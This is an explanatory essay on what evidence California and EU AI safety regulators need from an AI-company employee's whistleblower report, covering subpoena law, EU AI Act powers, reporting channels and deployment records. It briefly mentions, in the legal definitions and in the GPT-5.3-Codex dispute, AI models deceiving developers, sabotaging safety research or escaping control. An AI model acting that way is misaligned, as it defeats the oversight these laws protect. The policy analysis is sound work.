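# What evidence an AI safety regulator needs from an employee's report

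## The report, the regulator and the records

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing inside an organisation to a person or body with the power to act on it. In the AI industry, that body may now be a safety regulator. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has bound developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has had rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

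Under both laws, regulators depend on information that companies hold and outsiders cannot see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, called for a "trust but verify" approach and named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to achieve transparency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

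Suppose an engineer works for a company that trains large AI models. The company has published a safety framework, a public account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. In it, the company promises not to release any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of hacking ability until extra safeguards are in place and a named committee has approved them. The engineer opens a results page and sees that a new model has failed the test by scoring above the threshold. Six days later, the company starts selling access to the model. Nobody the engineer asks has heard of any new safeguards.

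The engineer wants to report to the Attorney General and has to decide what to send. One option is to copy the results file, the emails about it, or in principle the model itself. Another is to write two pages naming the test, the date, the file and the committee, with no attachments.

### Six kinds of record, in three forms

An artifact is any record or file that a developer produces in building, testing or running an AI system, from an email to the model itself. Six kinds matter most to a safety regulator:

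- Deployment decisions: the minutes, sign-off forms and risk memos that show who approved a model for use, when, and on what conditions.
- Internal communications: the emails, chat messages and comments in which staff discuss a model or a risk.
- Incident records: the tickets, timelines and reviews that a company writes when something goes wrong, with the system logs they draw on.
- Training logs: the record of a training run, including its settings, data, dates, measurements and saved versions of the model.
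- Evaluation results: the scores from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and the transcripts behind the scores. A transcript is the stored record of what a model received as instructions, wrote and did during one run.
- Model weights: the numbers learned in training that, with the right software, let anyone run the model.

The weights are the only item on this list that is the product itself rather than a document about it. A regulator can examine a model without possessing its weights. The company can give it black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, or white-box access, which also lets the tester inspect the model's internals.

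Information from any of these records can reach a regulator in three forms. A raw artifact is the original file or a full copy. A summary describes the file's contents, such as "the model scored above the threshold." A pointer identifies the artifact by name, date, place or keeper, precisely enough for a regulator to demand it without the employee handing it over. The engineer's pointer might give the title of the results page, the date of the test run, the shared drive that holds the file, and the name of the custodian (the person or team that keeps the record).

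The regulator has to take a summary on trust until something confirms it, but it can check a pointer, such as a file name, by looking up the record. A useful letter contains both, because a list of file names without an allegation would give the regulator no reason to look. A pointer also reveals much less than a copy, since the name of a transcript file rarely contains a trade secret, while the transcript may contain working instructions for an attack.

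### From the report to a remedy

If the engineer's case runs its full course, the regulator will sort the report from others, open an inquiry, obtain records, establish a violation and order a remedy. These five stages need different amounts of evidence, and much of the confusion about what a whistleblower "has to prove" comes from treating them as one.

A regulator needs the least evidence when it first sorts reports. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must offer developers and the public a way to report serious AI incidents. Such a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include documents. The law doesn't specify what an employee's report to the Attorney General must contain. At this stage, a report needs enough detail to distinguish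 it from a general complaint. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but it *may* choose whether to review those from the public, so a vague report from an individual might go no further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the design choices California still has to make.

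To open an inquiry, an official needs some reason to think that a particular rule applies and that particular conduct may have broken it. It is not always obvious whether a rule applies. SB 53 covers a "frontier developer", which has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on a "large" one, with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. Other companies may qualify without the public knowing, because a company's revenue may be common knowledge but the computing total for a training run is recorded in the training log. An employee who can say where to find that figure may settle whether the law applies.

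To obtain records, a regulator needs precise information more than proof. It uses compulsory power, its legal power to make a company hand over records, answer questions or give access. One example is the investigative subpoena, a formal order to produce records or testify that an authority issues before it files any lawsuit. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. A regulator may also send a preservation demand, an instruction not to delete or alter records that an investigation may need. The law a regulator acts under determines how much it must already know before it can compel anything.

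Proving a violation is much harder. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and only by suing, so the state has to persuade a court that each element of the violation is more likely true than not. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI in November 2026. An employee's letter will not be enough to prove a case of that kind, but the company's original documents might be.

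A regulator needs further evidence to choose a remedy. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, so the state needs evidence of how serious the breach was and how often it happened. The European Commission has a wider range of options. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls of models among the enforcement actions it can take from August 2026. A recall concerns the danger a model poses now, and last spring's minutes may be poor evidence of that.

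The engineer's report has to get through the regulator's screening, justify an inquiry and identify which records to demand, but it seldom has to prove the violation.

### The duties a report may concern

SB 53 lets AI companies choose their own safety tests, thresholds and safeguards, and makes those commitments binding. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards based on assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the review of assessments as part of any decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that departs from its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR.

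Whether the release was a breach therefore depends on the wording of the framework. If the framework commits the company to hold back any model above the threshold, the release was a breach. If it only commits the company to "consider" test results, the engineer's account could be entirely true without showing a violation of that duty.

California law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury; actual harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's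 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed types. Releasing an over-threshold model is not a critical safety incident if none of the four events has happened.

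SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks, and only they face the law's civil penalty for breaking it. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban could matter to the engineer because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or at release. If the summary for the new model left out the hacking score, the company may have made a misleading statement as well as broken its promise.

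Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has complied with every rule. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law, so it is uncertain what would happen after such a report.

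More of the European duties are standards of quality. They are heaviest for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, adds a duty to keep up-to-date technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request.

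The AI Omnibus, a late package of amendments, did not postpone any of this. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, and that the delays to December 2027 and August 2028 apply to high-risk AI *systems*, such as those built into regulated products.

Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess again. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the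 theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They also note that New York's RAISE Act, which is broadly similar to SB 53 but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Duty | What the regulator must prove | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework, and post material changes with reasons within 30 days | No adequate framework online, or a change without timely notice | Dated copies of the company's website; the framework's version history |
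| SB 53: follow the framework | A commitment in force on the day, and conduct that departed from it | The published framework; the deployment decision; the dated evaluation result |
| SB 53: publish a summary of risk assessments by the time of release | No summary, or one with required parts missing | The published summary; the release date; the internal assessments |
| SB 53: send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | An assessment exists, and no summary arrived on schedule | The state's own files; the internal assessment |
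| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | An event that meets the definition, the date of discovery, and no timely report | The incident record; messages that fix the date of discovery; the authorities' own files |
| SB 53: make no materially false or misleading statement | The statement, the facts it misstated, and why the good-faith exception fails | The statement; evaluation results; internal communications from before it |
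| EU: keep technical documentation | Documentation absent, out of date or incomplete | The documentation, or the company's failure to produce it |
| EU: evaluate the model to the state of the art | Tests missing or below that standard | Test plans, results and transcripts; sometimes access to the model |
| EU: assess and mitigate systemic risks | No proper assessment, or inadequate safeguards | The risk assessment; the deployment decision; sometimes access to the model |
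| EU: track and report serious incidents | The incident, when the company learned of it, and undue delay | The incident record; internal communications; the AI Office's own files |
| EU: protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Protection below an adequate level | Security audits, access logs and settings |

Most of these duties concern what a company did or stated by a certain date, and the usual proof is a dated document. For several of them, the regulator already holds part of the evidence. If a company failed to report an incident, the authorities can confirm from their own files that they received no report. They still need evidence that the incident happened and of the day the company discovered it, and a ticket or a chat message can supply both.

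The engineer's case depends on four facts: the framework contained the promise on the day of release, the model crossed the threshold, the company released the model, and it did so without the safeguards or the committee's approval. Anyone can look up the framework and the release date. The score is in an evaluation record, and any approval would be in the committee's minutes. Nobody has to rerun the hacking test, because even if it was badly designed and the model is harmless, the company promised to act on the score and did not.

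Fewer questions require examining the model itself. Under the European rules, a dispute over whether tests met the state of the art, or whether safeguards were adequate, may lead to someone testing the model again. Even then, much of the dispute can be argued from documents. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release, which can be checked against the dates. A false-statement case can also require testing if the company declared the model incapable of something and the regulator suspects otherwise. But the good-faith exception depends on what the company knew when it made the statement, so the regulator would still need documents. When a regulator does need to test a model, it needs the kind of access a company can grant on its own machines. Getting that access through an employee with a copy of the weights would be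 exceptionally dangerous.

### Whether a pointer is enough

On one view, an employee nearly always needs only to tell the regulator which records to ask for. The decisive records are mostly dated documents with known custodians, and a regulator with compulsory power can get them from the company. It will want the company's copies anyway, because an employee's copy contains only what that employee could reach, and the company's lawyers can ask what is missing and whether anyone has altered it. SB 53 also seems to support this view. It protects a covered employee who discloses "information" with reasonable cause to believe that it shows a violation or a serious danger, and its text doesn't require the employee to hand over a document. Copying documents also creates risks for the employee and sometimes for the public. SB 53 instructs state officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and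 national security before they pass an employee's report to other agencies, which suggests that legislators saw even the reports as hazardous.

The opposing view is that some reports fail without the material itself. A busy office may receive a technical allegation from a stranger, which the company denies, and have nobody on staff who can tell who is right. LawAI argues that the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise to judge such claims. Until they have it, they may consider a page of results where they would disregard a letter.

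Records also disappear, and a report that points to a deleted file gives the regulator only a summary. The EU Code recognises that information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. Signatories to the Code keep incident documentation for at least five years. SB 53 has no comparable general rule. Its one retention duty covers the unredacted versions of documents that a company publishes with redactions.

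Some reports warn of danger where no one has broken a rule. If the regulator cannot demand the records in such a case, a precise description of them won't help it obtain them, and the employee's own copy may be the only evidence it ever sees. This argument is weaker for the duties in the table, where there is a violation to investigate.

The disagreement is largely about facts that differ from case to case: whether the regulator can compel the company to hand over the record, whether the record will still exist when the demand arrives, and whether the employee knows enough to describe it. The engineer is well placed on all three. The results file is on a shared drive, the committee keeps minutes, and SB 53 clearly covers the alleged breach. But if the company overwrites the results page with each new model and keeps no earlier version, the engineer's screenshot could be the only surviving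 evidence that the model had crossed the threshold before its release.

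## How much a regulator must know before it can demand records

In both California and the European Union, an authority needs little or no evidence of a violation to demand documents, but it needs more to enter a building, test a model or take one off the market. If the engineer sent only the two-page letter, with no attachments, California's Attorney General could lawfully demand the results file, and could probably do so with a much weaker letter.

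### Subpoenas

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, had ordered twenty salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and a court had backed the order. The companies reported that they had complied. About four years later, in 1947, the FTC demanded far more detailed reports, with price lists going back to January 1944. It had no evidence that anyone had returned to the old practices. Two of the companies refused and accused the FTC of a "fishing expedition."

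In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the companies objected that the Federal Trade Commission was merely fishing for evidence of guilt. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, assumed for the sake of argument that they were right and upheld the demand anyway. He reasoned that courts cannot go looking for evidence because their job is to decide disputes that other people bring to them, whereas an agency's job is to find out whether anyone is breaking the law it enforces. He compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it is not. *Recent Decisions* (1951), a law review note, observed that earlier courts had wanted probable cause to believe that a specific violation had occurred, while agencies could now apparently summon evidence on mere suspicion.

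The Court still required that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be "too indefinite", and that the information be reasonably relevant. None of these conditions concerns the strength of the agency's evidence. The Court also expected a company that found a demand excessive to try negotiating with the agency before complaining to a judge, which neither salt company had done.

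California gives similar powers to the head of each state department. *Government Code section 11180* lets department heads investigate matters under their department's jurisdiction, and *Government Code section 11181* lets them subpoena documents, "tangible things" and testimony, and send written questions. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, has these powers as head of the state's Department of Justice.

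The California Supreme Court considered a demand for records in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). In December 1960, a deputy attorney general was investigating whether makers of concrete blocks were breaking competition law, and subpoenaed about fifteen months of documents from one of them, Rocklite. The state had not charged anyone, and no hearing was pending. When Rocklite did not comply, a lower court held it in contempt, fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents.

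The California Supreme Court held that the Attorney General needed neither a charge nor a hearing to demand records. It quoted Jackson's comparison with a grand jury and adopted the same three conditions. It also held that neither a company nor the person who keeps its records can withhold them by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. Although the state had ample grounds for its subpoena, the court cancelled the contempt order because the state had handed the papers to a sales manager and an office manager without the notice the law required.

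If a company objects to a subpoena and refuses to comply, the department head has to ask a court for an order to enforce it under Government Code section 11187. The court decides whether the objection is valid, and the company can be held in contempt only if it disobeys the order.

The engineer's letter easily meets the three conditions. SB 53 puts the company's promises within the Attorney General's authority, the test result and the committee's minutes are plainly relevant, and the letter names both. A vaguer letter would probably also be enough. The FTC's order in *Morton Salt* covered more than three years of prices and terms of sale, and the Court found nothing wrong with it on its face. By that standard, a subpoena for "all evaluation results for this model since January" should be definite enough.

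The exact file name is therefore more useful in practice than in law. If the state asks for all evaluation results and receives forty of the forty-one files, it may have no way of knowing that one is missing. If it already knows that file's title and date, it can ask where the file is.

### Entering the premises

An official needs a better reason to enter and inspect a company than to demand its records. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho business owner refused to let in an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The government argued that inspectors need surprise because an employer with advance warning can quickly correct or disguise many violations. The U.S. Supreme Court still required a warrant, and pointed out that the agency could seek one without telling the employer.

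An agency can get a warrant to inspect a business by showing a judge either that it has specific evidence of an existing violation or that it chose the business under a neutral plan, based for example on the industry and the number of employees. Neither requires the probable cause that police need in a criminal case. The bar is still higher than for a subpoena, because a judge must approve the reason in advance and curiosity about one company isn't enough.

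An employee's report can supply the specific evidence. The Court noted that workers can report suspected violations to OSHA in writing and request an inspection. The statute requires the agency to inspect if it finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation or danger exists. The Court also reasoned that an employer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what employees observe in their daily work, so the government may use what they report. But employees' freedom to report does not allow the agency to inspect without a warrant.

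Legislators can sometimes remove the warrant requirement. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mine safety case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a law authorising warrantless inspections of business premises does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

Most of an AI developer's relevant records are files on a server, so a regulator can subpoena them without visiting the office. The government's worry about losing the element of surprise still applies. The company learns from the subpoena exactly what the regulator is looking for, and a dishonest company can delete a results page faster than a factory owner can repair a machine.

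### The European powers

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since August, require more justification as they become more intrusive.

A regulator needs to know the least when it requests documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. As in California, a good description of the file helps officials specify what they need, because they can ask for a record more precisely when they know it exists.

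The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it tests a model. Article 92 then allows an evaluation if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. To assess compliance, the Office must therefore seek documents first. The Commission can request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send it inputs and receive its outputs, or through other technical means, including source code.

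Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, testers' access to a model can include its weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. An employee who thinks the AI Office should examine a model therefore has to give it a reason to do so, but doesn't need to take the model itself.

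A regulator's reason for demanding records can be a suspected risk rather than a broken rule. *Article 90* lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An alert must describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons, but it doesn't have to include company documents. Under a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it and decide whether to use its powers. If the office asks for more information, the alert isn't complete until that arrives.

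Only the panel can issue an alert, so an employee has no right to start this process. But the panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative, and that could presumably cover what an employee has told it. Alerts give Europe a way to investigate a dangerous model whose developer has complied with every rule, and SB 53 has no clear equivalent.

A regulator must know still more before it can make a company change what it does. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also require a developer to comply with certain duties, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

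Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. This is one of the few points in the European process where an employee's own copy of a record could make a difference, because the model might be released before the company's deadline to produce its copy.

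*Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the underlying rules, ignoring a request for documents, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. A developer therefore risks the same maximum fine for hiding a bad test result as for the breach the result would have revealed. In California, the Attorney General has to go to court before a refusal becomes contempt.

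In guidance on what would change in August 2026, the European Commission called informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and said it may turn to formal powers when those are not sufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office is more likely to follow up an employee's report that names the file to request.

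### What the reporting channels require

The AI Office has three channels for outside reports. The European Commission's Whistleblower Tool is for people with a professional connection to AI developers, and its Complaint Tool covers only AI *systems* that the Office supervises. The third channel is for businesses that build products on another company's model, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the rules for it.

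| Channel | Anonymous? | What the person must provide | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | Yes, if the person wishes | A report of a suspected violation or harmful practice | Accepted |
| Complaint Tool | No | The country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement | Optional |
| Channel for downstream providers | No | Reasons, and enough information to assess the alleged infringement | Encouraged "where possible" |

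The engineer can use only the first, because the Complaint Tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers. The Complaint Tool's name could lead an employee to choose it by mistake.

The Whistleblower Tool has a secure inbox through which officials can ask an anonymous person follow-up questions, which makes it much easier to rely on a description. If the engineer's first message leaves out the name of the shared drive, the AI Office can ask for it. According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

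A whistleblower doesn't need definite proof to be protected under EU law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that the law protects a person who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it and may have shown a violation. The Initiative supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, and it advised the Commission on the channel's policies. The protection has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but only for people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco without such a contract can use the channel, but would have to look elsewhere for protection from retaliation.

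An employee who sends documents to the Commission also risks having the company or its advisers see them. Under the implementing regulation, a company that faces a possible fine can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received preliminary findings. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and a small group of its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest. People who voluntarily supply documents or information agree to this access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to the person who submitted it outweighs the company's need to see it. According to AIWI, the AI Office has promised to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties.

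It isn't clear how well these protections would work for a copied document. If only six people could open a page, a screenshot of it may identify its source even without a name on it. A letter can also identify its writer, but the Commission can act on a letter that only says where to look, and build its case on the file that the company then produces.

California's test for protecting an employee, "reasonable cause to believe", is close to the European one. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers and notes that every employee can rely on it when reporting a violation, because California's older whistleblower law also applies. Only the risk staff covered by SB 53 can rely on it when reporting a danger that involves no violation. Contractors generally can't rely on it, even though AI companies often hire them to test models.

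To use a company's own anonymous reporting channel, an employee needs only to believe in good faith that there is a problem. LawAI points out that someone could use that channel properly, lose their anonymity and be punished, and then have no claim under SB 53 because their good-faith belief fell short of reasonable cause.

The employee therefore needs a firmer basis than the Attorney General does. A rumour overheard at lunch might justify a subpoena, since suspicion is enough, but it might not protect the employee who passed it on. The engineer is in a much better position because they saw the score, noted the release date and asked colleagues about the safeguards. Neither test requires a copy of the results page, although a note of what was on it and when the engineer saw it could help if the company disputed their account.

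California gives employees less assurance of confidentiality than the AI Office does. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not require the state's external channels to keep reports anonymous or confidential. Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General's office has reviewed.

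### Recipients that cannot compel

So far, the engineer's letter has gone to someone who can demand the file, but other recipients may lack that power. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate where no one has broken the law, which matters because the first condition in *Morton Salt* is that the inquiry be within the official's authority. A subpoena fails if the inquiry is outside that authority, but rarely because the evidence is weak.

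Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe such a case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A routine safety test reveals that a new model, once someone bypasses its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, then releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal.

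SB 53, which became law a few months later, might still not cover the case. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tens of millions of dollars in damage falls far short of that threshold. LawAI also reads the definition of catastrophic risk as excluding human-directed cyberattacks, whatever their scale. The Attorney General would need some other legal basis to demand the test results unless the attacks threatened enough lives and the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

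The facts are very close to the engineer's, except that the engineer's company had promised in its safety framework not to release a model with that score. That promise brings the matter within the Attorney General's authority. An employee who is worried about a danger but can't name a law the company has broken may be able to find a possible violation by reading the company's framework and public statements. If the danger contradicts one of them, the employee can report that, and the state has grounds to demand the records.

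If there is no such contradiction, the recipient can ask the company for the file, but must accept a refusal, or it can pass the report to an authority that can compel the company to produce the file. If neither works, the recipient has only what the employee brought. This is the strongest argument for supplying some original material, and it rests on the recipient's inability to demand records rather than on any requirement that whistleblowers prove their case.

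The problem is most serious at the federal level. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, but LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Bullock and Arnold described the US government's powers to gather information about AI as "almost nonexistent" in 2025. Where someone may have broken the law, Section 11181 lets California's Attorney General share evidence from an investigation with federal prosecutors responsible for the same unlawful activity, provided they agree to keep it confidential. An employee who wants federal officials to see the records may therefore do better by writing to the Attorney General first.

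New York protects a wider range of reports. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even without a violation. The danger can be to a single person. The law protects the person who reports, but it does not settle whether the official who receives the report can demand anything. Nobody can yet report a breach of New York's RAISE Act, because it does not take effect until January.

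Congress has been considering similar protection for the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical provisions in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law as of August 2026. The proposals would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch prefer this to SB 53's threshold, which they consider too high for risks as uncertain as those from advanced AI.

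The bill would not help the recipient check what it was told. Bullock and Arnold say one advantage of the bill is that it places no new duties on companies except to refrain from retaliating. This makes it easier to pass, but it also means the bill would not require companies to report anything or answer questions. An employee could safely warn a federal office about a dangerous model and name the exact file that proves it, and the office would still have no way to make the company hand the file over.

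## Deployment decisions and internal communications

The engineer's letter alleges that a company released a model without its committee's approval. If the Attorney General takes up the case, the committee's records are the obvious place to start. They should show whether anyone approved the release, and staff messages may show what the decision-makers knew.

### What a release leaves behind

Large developers usually put a model through several internal steps before release, and each step tends to produce a record:

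- A risk sign-off, in which a named person or committee accepts the risk that remains after testing.
- An approval form or ticket, with the approver, the date and any conditions.
- Meeting notes, which list who attended, what evidence they saw and who objected.
- A launch checklist, which tracks whether staff finished required tasks such as installing safeguards.
- An exception, which lets a team skip or postpone a required step.

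A request for an exception can be especially useful to an investigator, because the person making it has to identify the rule the team isn't going to follow.

A company's description of its own process helps an investigator decide where to look. According to ETV Bharat, the safety framework OpenAI announced in 2023 called for a Safety Advisory Group to review all safety reports and send them to leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership would make decisions, and the board could reverse them. If OpenAI followed that process, all three should have a copy of every report. A report that the board never received would be a departure from the process.

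Outsiders learn little about how AI companies' safety panels behave. Zico Kolter, who leads the safety panel on OpenAI's board, told reporters that the panel can request delays to a release until the company meets its conditions. According to Fortune (2025), he declined to say whether the panel had ever had to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether the panel challenges releases or approves them all, but a regulator could find out by subpoenaing its minutes.

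### Comparing the decision with the framework

Companies revise their frameworks, so the investigator first finds the version that applied on the day of release, then checks whether it covered that release. When security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model in 2025, CyberScoop reported that the company's framework focused on deployments that had a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an existing safeguards report did not address. Under a clause like that, a company can release an updated model without a new report if it has good grounds to think the model won't cross a new threshold. The investigator would then want the record of that judgement and the date it was made.

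If the framework does apply, the investigator checks who took the steps the commitment required, and when. Suppose the engineer's model failed its test on 3 March and went on sale on 9 March. A committee approval dated 12 March would confirm the breach, even if the committee would have approved the model before it went on sale.

This method works best against companies that make precise promises. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that if the law protected only employees who report breaches of company policy, companies would have a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 avoids that problem because it also protects some reports of danger that involve no violation, but its penalties for breaking a framework are still easier to impose on a company that wrote a clear one.

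The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made this kind of comparison in February 2026 using public documents. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project argued that, at that level, the framework required extra safeguards against a model acting on its own aims, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

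OpenAI denied the allegation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in the model.

This allegation could be specific without a leaked file because the risk rating, the commitment and the release date were all public. The public documents didn't show how the advisory group understood the clause before the release. The company's defence is much stronger if the group's notes from that week show members reading the clause as OpenAI now does and checking the model for autonomy, but that reading looks like an excuse if it first appears in an email sent after the complaint. An employee who knew the meeting's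 date and the note-taker's name could tell the Attorney General exactly which records to demand.

### When the approval is missing

If an investigator asks for the record of an approval and receives nothing, the company may still have given the approval. Someone may have lost the form, or the committee may have agreed over the phone. The missing record is stronger evidence that nobody approved if the company normally keeps a record of every approval. Section 1272 of California's Evidence Code similarly lets a party use the absence of a business record to show that an event did not happen, provided that the business regularly recorded such events at the time and kept the records, and that its methods make the absence a trustworthy sign.

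The regulator also needs the records of other releases to judge whether a missing form is unusual. If the committee signed a form for each of eleven earlier models, the lack of one for the twelfth is hard to explain. The engineer can help by describing which form the committee uses, where it files completed forms, and which earlier models have one.

A dispute about Microsoft's Bing search engine concerned a missing approval. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this review.

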